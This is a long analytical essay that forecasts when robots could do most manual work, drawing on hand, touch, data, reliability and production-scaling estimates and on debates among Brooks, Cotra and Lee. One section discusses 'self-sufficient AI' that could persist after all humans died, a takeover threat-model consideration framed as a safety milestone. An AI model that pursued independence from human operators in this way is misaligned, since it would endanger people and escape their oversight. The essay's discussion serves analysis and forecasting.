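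Other experiments suggest that how a policy uses touch matters a great deal. In *TacMind* (2026), giving a policy live touch data raised its average success rate from 27.7% to 31.3%, and also training it to predict upcoming touch data raised the rate to 34.1%. In *RATE* (2026), a different way of processing touch reached 72.0% on four simulated tasks such as inserting an HDMI plug. That was 23 points above the best competing method, and it used a smaller model than many of the others. Xing and colleagues also found a large benefit from touch, but their demonstrations came from a program that paired each touch with the right correction.

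GPT-6 Astra gained much more from forces written as numbers than from raw touch-sensor images, which supports Brooks's point about preparing the data. In general, touch helps if the signal comes in a usable form and the policy has learned how to respond to it. Companies can work on both without making an artificial skin as sensitive as a person's. Clara Collier, who moderated Cotra and Lee's debate, relayed a similar reply to Brooks: self-driving cars make up for cameras that are worse than human eyes by adding lidar and radar, and a robot hand could likewise combine pressure sensors with infrared.

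### What to watch until the end of 2028

These diagnoses are useful only if some observation could prove them wrong, so the table gives a prediction based on each one for the next two years.

| Main limit | If this is right, by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands and touch | Robots without touch improve at folding and tidying but stall at tight insertions and hand tools | A robot with only cameras and a simple gripper plugs in unfamiliar lamps as reliably as a person steering it |
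| Data | Success on new tasks rises steadily as recordings grow, and the companies with the most varied recordings lead | Recordings grow tenfold and contact-rich tasks barely improve, or a model with little robot data does just as well |
| Models | Each new model does much better on the same robots, including at precise tasks | New models plan better but still fail at precise tasks that people can do by steering the same robots |
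| Reliability and repair | Laboratory scores rise quickly, but few robots work for months without a minder | Companies rent out general-purpose robots that run for thousands of hours with rare repairs, at less than the cost of a worker |

The comparisons in the last column are fair only if the developer counts every attempt and the objects are new to the robot. Otherwise, a single impressive robot could have a hidden advantage, such as months of practice on the test objects.

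Cotra would expect slower progress if general-purpose robotics stagnated, and wants to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. Lee would expect faster progress if humanoids became more numerous, more capable, cheaper and easier to repair, all more quickly than expected.

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, an update from mid-2026, Brooks still predicts that dexterous robot hands won't be generally available before 2030. This may be hard to judge, because laboratories can already buy many-fingered hands. A clearer test would be whether a hand on general sale can work for months at varied jobs, including some that use tools.

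The case that a lack of robot data holds manipulation back has partly weakened. On several benchmarks, language models with no training on robot control for the task now beat policies that learned from thousands of hours of robot recordings. But the language models are ahead mostly because they understand the task better, and Playground suspects that AI companies have begun to train them on robot data too.

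### Where two diagnoses can both be right

Brooks's complaint about touch is partly about data, because nobody has a large collection of touch recordings. A company that put good force sensors in its hand-held grippers and recorded people at work for a million hours would address both problems. According to the notes for The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg*, Goldberg agrees robotics may have "lost its way", but simpler grippers often do better than human-like hands.

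The MIT roboticist Pulkit Agrawal combines three of the diagnoses. In Woods (2025), *Force-Centric Dexterous Robotic Manipulation with MIT CSAIL Associate Professor Pulkit Agrawal*, Agrawal calls human-level use of the hands the biggest challenge in robotics and says that engineers should design hands and algorithms around forces instead of positions. Agrawal plans to get the data from simulation, which Goldberg considers unreliable for handling objects. Both could be right, depending on the task. Robot hands have learned to use pliers and hammers through simulation, but it is much less dependable for inserting a tight plug.

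Better models could also make robots more reliable. A robot that notices a loose grip early drops fewer things, and one that stops pushing when a plug jams puts less strain on its motors. Cheap, durable robots could make up for having poor hands. Lee suggests that if reliable humanoids with crude hands became common, people could redesign equipment with bigger knobs to suit them. In a home, that might mean a lamp with a magnetic plug that a robot only has to bring close to the socket.

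The main limit probably also differs between the lamp and the wrench. People steering a robot can insert USB plugs almost every time, and GPT-6 Astra inserted all ten power plugs in Shan and colleagues' test using existing force and touch sensors. The missing part for that step seems to be a fast policy that makes good use of touch. No comparable test shows a robot hand picking up an ordinary wrench, shifting its grip and pulling hard, even with a person in control. The hand itself may therefore still be the limit for the wrench, and better models alone may not be enough.

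## How soon robots could do most manual work

Suppose engineers solved the problems of hands, touch and data tomorrow. Robots still wouldn't do most manual work for years, because somebody would have to make them reliable, build millions of them and persuade customers to use them. Turning a success rate into a date takes five steps:

1. Name the milestone: what robots have to do, where, and how reliably.
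2. Estimate when somebody will first show a system that can do it.
3. Add the time that system needs to become reliable enough for customers.
4. Add the time manufacturers need to build enough robots.
5. Add the time customers and regulators need to accept them.

Tests with a lamp or a wrench help with the first three steps. They require a forecaster to define the job, they show whether any robot can do it, and their failure rates show how much more reliable robots need to become. They don't show how many gears suppliers can make or whether a nursing home will let a robot near its residents.

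### The milestone and the first capable robot

Forecasts about manual work often disagree because some forecasters mean the first laboratory demonstration and others mean robots replacing workers. The two may be decades apart. Denain and Rivière note that billions of people do physical work. If the number is two billion, a reasonable milestone for "most manual work" is robots doing the work of one billion of them.

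In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), Brooks blamed many bad predictions on people confusing the speeds of four processes. New research ideas take 10 to 20 years to produce solid laboratory demonstrations. Hype spreads within months. Mass adoption of a well-engineered product usually takes 20 years or more, even for software, and reshaping an economy takes more than 50 years.

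In *The One Nine Thesis*, the technology writer Jacob Rintamaki said he believed robots could handle objects at human speed, with at least 90% general reliability in the real world, by the end of 2026. The closest test so far is Figure's trial in unfamiliar homes, where the robot succeeded 56% of the time and was still slow. Robots have improved rapidly, as Rintamaki expected, but with the deadline close, they look unlikely to reach the speed and reliability he forecast.

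Separate systems can already do most of the steps in plugging in a lamp, so a robot that does the whole job in unfamiliar homes could plausibly appear within two or three years. Using a wrench looks further off, because nobody seems to have measured how often robots succeed with an ordinary one.

Prediction markets and surveys need the same care, because their questions resolve at different steps. Denain and Rivière published a set of robotics questions with Metaculus alongside their April report, and the site also has the older question about a reliable household robot. A question that resolves when a company demonstrates a robot gives a date for step 2, while one that resolves on sales gives a date for step 4 or 5. The demonstration date is too early an estimate of when robots will do the housework, because most of the wait comes after step 2.

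### Reliability and the example of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of a machine going from a working demonstration to paid, everyday use. Most of these dates come from Brooks's essay and from Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*:

| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Brooks attends a talk showing Ernst Dickmanns's car driving itself on a freeway near Munich |
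| 2007 | The DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest run by a US defence agency, makes the idea seem practical |
| 2012 | Brooks rides in Google's prototype on a Californian freeway |
| 2023 | General Motors suspends its Cruise taxis after one drags a pedestrian, and closes the company a year later |
| 2025 | Waymo, Google's sister company, carries passengers in five US cities |
| 2026 | Waymo sets out to add five more cities, but in May it pulls back from freeways after safety incidents |

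Brooks also keeps a list of 20 forecasts by car and technology executives from around 2017. Eighteen were for 2025 or earlier, and none had come true by January 2026.

Waymo's cars still need people. Brooks describes remote staff who give a car instructions when it can't handle a situation, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark traffic lights, but they sent staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed and stationary cars blocked intersections. A company that rents out household robots with remote helpers could have the same trouble if many robots got stuck at once.

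The case can also give a rough number of years. Moravec's industrial customers would accept one failure in about 3,600 jobs, or 0.028%. Figure's robot failed 44% of the time, so reaching that standard means halving its failure rate about

log₂(0.44 ÷ 0.00028) ≈ 10.6 times

Lee's example of Waymo suggests how quickly robots might become more reliable. Going from 99% to 99.99% means cutting failures a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 halvings. If Waymo took the past decade to do that, its failures halved about every 18 months. At that pace, Figure's robot would need 16 years and would reach the standard around 2042. If its failures halved every six months, it would need just over five years.

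Lee's percentages are round numbers chosen to make a point, so the 16 years could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Robots have some advantages over self-driving cars. A robot that drops a towel hurts nobody and can try again, so companies can deploy imperfect robots earlier and learn from them. Today's companies also start with far better AI than Google had in 2012. But manual work includes thousands of tasks, many of which depend on touch, while driving is one task with almost no contact.

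The choice of starting point matters even more. Waymo reached five cities 38 years after the Munich car of 1987, but only 13 years after Brooks's 2012 ride in the prototype. Robots that tidy unfamiliar homes seem closer to the 2012 stage. Robots that tighten a nut with an ordinary wrench may not have reached even the 1987 stage.

### Building enough robots

Production is the easiest step to calculate. Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Suppose they reach 50,000 a year and need to get to 10 million:

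log₂(10,000,000 ÷ 50,000) = log₂(200) ≈ 7.6 doublings

The time this takes depends entirely on how fast production doubles. Denain and Rivière estimated doubling times for several kinds of robot from 2022 to 2025, and they give very different answers:

| If humanoid production grows like that of | Doubling time | Time from 50,000 to 10 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids so far | 6 months | 3.8 years |
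| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 6.4 years |
| Drones | 33 months | 21 years |
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 62 years |

Denain and Rivière don't trust the six-month figure, because it is based on so few robots. Continuing that trend would mean about 75 million humanoids in 2031, which they call much more speculative than their other projections.

So they also ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough to create enormous demand. In past emergencies, such as American tank building in the Second World War, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 2.2. The American synthetic rubber industry started from almost nothing and took four years to build, despite huge government spending.

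Factories would cause the first delay. Building a new one takes six to nine months in China if money is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries, though converting a car plant to make robots takes only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas and 40,000 to 120,000 workers to run them.

Precision gears would be the next limit. The world now makes enough of the gears used in large joints for about 500,000 humanoids a year, and production starting from 50,000 would reach that limit after 3.3 doublings. Ten million humanoids with six planetary gearboxes each would need 60 million gearboxes, and about 3 million are made now. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output 10 to 30 times under intense demand, partly because these gears don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chipmaking. Hands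 with many motors would make the shortage worse.

If demand took off at the end of 2027, they think manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. These estimates assume ordinary human engineers and managers. Robots that helped build factories could speed things up, but only after the first waves were in use.

### Getting people to use them

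Brooks quotes the chief executive of a humanoid robot company who expects robots in 10% of American households by 2030. That would take about 13 million robots, since the United States has about 130 million households. If world production grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 to 10 million a year at the end of 2030, the upper end of Denain and Rivière's plausible range, manufacturers would make only about 7.5 million robots in those three years. That is too few to meet the forecast, even if every robot went to an American home.

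Price and safety are also obstacles. The Bloomberg columnist Thomas Black (2026), in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype*, writes that the latest robots from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, charge faster and work longer between charges, but that their relatively high cost stands in the way of widespread use. Brooks told Deccan Herald that he wouldn't go within three feet of a humanoid, because one that loses its balance is dangerous. Factories can fence robots off, but that isn't possible in care work, which involves touching people. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids fetch coffee and change sheets, and say it will remain fiction unless engineers make robots safe.

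A reader of Brooks's essay objected that technologies now spread much faster than the car did. Brooks replied that people always think their own time is different. The reader has a point about software, since chatbots spread within a few years. But chatbots ran on phones and computers that people already owned, while somebody has to buy, deliver and repair every robot.

### A date from start to finish

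The five steps can now give a date for when robots could do the work of one billion people. If each robot works three shifts and is twice as productive as an average worker, as Forethought assumes, it might do the work of six people, so this would take about 167 million robots. The table starts with a first capable robot that succeeds as often as Figure's does now, and assumes that manufacturers will be making 50,000 robots a year when it becomes reliable.

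| Step | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| First capable robot for most manual tasks | 2028 | 2035 |
| Reliable enough | 2033 (failures halve every 6 months) | 2051 (every 18 months) |
| 167 million built | 2039 (production doubles every 6 months) | 2062 (every year) |
| Customers have put them to work | 2041 | 2072 |

The first dates and the two to ten years for adoption are guesses, so the 31-year gap is more informative than the dates at either end. More than a third of that gap comes from reliability, the step forecasters most often leave out.

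Adding the steps overstates the time because companies will start building factories before the robots are perfect, but it also understates the time because slow robots would be needed in larger numbers. A robot can work 168 hours a week to a person's 40, but if it is five times slower, as Physical Intelligence's towel-folding robots are, it does less than one person's work. If each robot did one person's work, manufacturers would need a billion robots, or about 2.6 more doublings, not counting replacements for any that wear out.

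### Cotra and Lee on AI that needs no people

In their 2026 debate, Cotra and Lee set a much more demanding milestone called self-sufficient AI, Cotra's term for AI systems that could keep running and growing in number after every person had died. This milestone matters for safety because an AI system that needs people to run its power plants would destroy itself by killing them.

Cotra thinks it is more likely than not that robots could do most manual work within ten years. Lee puts the chance of this within 20 years below 10%, with a median estimate of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Even after someone builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body, Lee expects it would take another 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million to a billion robots that are cheap to run and easy to repair.

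Cotra's date leaves little time to develop reliable robots. If ten million robots were enough, and production doubled every six months from 50,000 a year, building them would take about four years, so reliable robots would have to exist by about 2032. Cotra expects companies to automate physical and mental work at the same time, with general improvements in AI speeding up both.

Robots may also need knowledge that tasks like plugging in a lamp don't test. Lee suggests that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting the plants might take decades, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies have good reason to train AI on that knowledge, since chip supply limits the growth of AI. Cotra also expects that by the time robots can do the physical work, AI will be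 clever enough to read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

They also disagree about how many people AI would need before it became self-sufficient. Cotra can imagine thousands of people handling the leftover tasks among millions of robots, while Lee thinks it would take far more, because those tasks are scattered across the world. Lee compares copying the human body to building a mechanical bird. Aircraft outperform birds in many ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that flies as efficiently as a bird and lands on a branch. Cotra thinks superintelligent AI might instead invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, which would make progress on humanoids irrelevant. Lee agrees that smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks a new approach could take decades to develop.

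Both named things to watch over the next two or three years. The evidence so far favours Cotra on software:

| What they would watch | Late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Cotra: general-purpose robot software keeps improving | Yes. The best policies do 43% of the tasks that Playground tracks reliably, up from 25% three months earlier |
| Cotra: better robot hands | Unclear. Most of the recent gains came from better models on existing hands |
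| Cotra: robots take over more of the work behind AI, from mines to chip plants | Little sign. The best-known new deployments are in battery and car factories, warehouses and laundries |
| Both: more humanoids | Yes, but from a tiny base |
| Lee: more capable humanoids | Yes, most clearly in Figure's 30-home trial |
| Lee: cheaper humanoids | Mixed. Some cost under $20,000, but Figure's current model costs $130,000 |
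| Lee: humanoids that are easier to repair | Hardly any public evidence |

Lee also said that rapid progress in robotics with few humanoids would suggest that people still have an essential role. That combination describes 2025 well, when manufacturers made about 35 robotic arms for every humanoid. Agility's quarterly reports should give outsiders better information on repairs, because the company will have to discuss mechanical problems with investors.

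### AI that directs human workers

AI could greatly increase physical production before robots can use their hands well. In an article for Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar call rapid, self-reinforcing growth in physical production an industrial explosion, and divide it into three phases. In the first, AI directs human workers. In the second, robots replace the workers and build more robots. In the third, tiny machines build things at the atomic scale.

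In the first phase, which needs no robot hands, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would tell each of them what to do next and reorganise the factory around them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make individual workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the workforce. Multiplied together, these gains come to 12 times today's physical output, which they round to about ten.

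That seems high. The factor of three for firms assumes that every firm could match the best ones, but some of the best firms' advantage comes from brands, locations and equipment that AI can't copy. People might also refuse. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a society of workers with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots can do everything, but hopes that people wouldn't put up with it. Even a doubling of output would be a huge economic change, and it wouldn't require robots that can do ordinary manual tasks.

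In the second phase, the speed depends on how long robots and factories take to produce as many new ones. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this in two ways. First, American manufacturers produced about 48 cents of value in 2022 for each dollar of their physical capital, so they could reproduce that capital in about two years. Running day and night under better management might cut that to one year. Second, a robot that does the work of six people, each paid $40,000 a year, earns $240,000 a year, so it would pay back a $100,000 price in five months. Building new factories from scratch lengthens that to between one and two years, and cheaper labour shortens it to about a year. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

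Both estimates assume that AI can already use robots as well as people use their bodies. The lamp and wrench results show this isn't true yet. Davidson and Hadshar describe the article as a rough note and are not very confident in its methods.

### Brooks's record and the case for haste

Brooks has published dated predictions since January 2018 and scores them in public, which few forecasters do. Most of them give the earliest year in which something could happen:

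| Brooks's 2018 prediction | Earliest date | Brooks's verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot taxis in 50 of the 100 largest US cities | 2028 | Safe, since Waymo expects to be in about ten by the end of 2026 |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | 2028 | Safe, with no plausible demonstration so far |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as bathing | 2028 | Safe, with no solid demonstration of even one |
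| A laboratory robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Not yet |
| The same robot as an expensive product | 2030 | In danger of being too early |

This is a good record, but a prediction that something will happen "not before 2030" is wrong only if it happens sooner. Brooks does set a deadline for robot hands, which he hopes will be generally available by 2040.

Whether Brooks's best-known miss was actually wrong depends on what counts as driverless. He predicted that no robot taxi service would pick up and drop off passengers wherever they liked in a major US city before 2032. By January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's service in San Francisco looked and felt like that, but he didn't count it as driverless because of its remote human helpers, although a passenger probably would. The same dispute will arise over household robots that call an operator twice a day.

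In his mid-2026 update, which also came before Figure's trial, Brooks complained that companies show humanoids in "homes" that are really film sets with wide, clear walkways. Figure addressed part of that complaint by renting 30 real homes, though its robots didn't need to climb stairs to tidy a bedroom.

In November, The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) argued the opposite, that humanoids will arrive sooner than people think and may go into homes first. A companion article, which appeared in Croatian as Jutarnji list's *Pripremite se, stižu roboti. Sve će se promijeniti* (2026), argues that any debate about AI and the economy is incomplete unless it gives general-purpose robots an important place. According to a Russian summary, Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), the magazine also says that unreliable mechanisms, limited durability and high cost still prevent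 humanoids from replacing workers on a large scale.

The recent speed-up in progress on benchmarks is good evidence that robots could do most manual work soon. Another reason to expect this is that developers have used little computing power so far. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics*, from the newsletter multipliercg, cites Epoch AI's finding that the largest models for handling objects train on about 1% of the computing power used for leading models in other fields. Companies could increase that amount quickly if doing so turned out to help, though according to the newsletter, data is the tighter limit.

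The claim about homes is more doubtful. Companies want recordings from homes, so they could well start selling robots there, but most robots that work reliably without an operator are still at work sites. Companies could sell many household robots by 2030 without automating much housework.

### Machines that never take the test

Specialised machines might do most manual work without any robot plugging in a lamp or picking up a wrench. Factories already tighten bolts with motorised sockets, and dishwashers clean plates without holding a sponge. An electrician can wire a lamp into the wall so that it needs no plug. Lee argues that for most tasks, a robot simpler, cheaper and more durable than a humanoid can already do 90% of the work if a person puts the box of parts beside it.

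François Candelon and Pierre Asséo (2026) predict in *The jagged frontier gets a body* that physical AI will spread task by task. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told Deccan Herald that companies can get value from general-purpose robots without human-level dexterity. Brooks expects successful future "humanoids" to have wheels, grippers and different shapes for different jobs.

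If this is right, a forecaster who waits for robots to pass the lamp test could miss most of the change. If specialised machines did 95% of manual work, the same number of people could support up to 20 times as much output (1 ÷ 0.05). At 99%, they could support up to 100 times as much. The real gain would be smaller because workers can't be everywhere at once, but the economy would still change enormously, even if robots struggled to plug in a lamp.

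The objection is much weaker for repairs, because the same repair rarely comes up often enough to justify a special machine. Someone has to reconnect a loose cable behind a cabinet or free a rusted nut in a crawl space, usually in a building designed for human hands. Engineers could design new equipment so that robots can swap whole parts, but replacing everything already in use would take decades.

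So tasks like plugging in a lamp or using a wrench are good guides to when AI could manage without people, because the last 1% of the work includes repairing the specialised machines, though they are poor guides to when machines will produce most goods.
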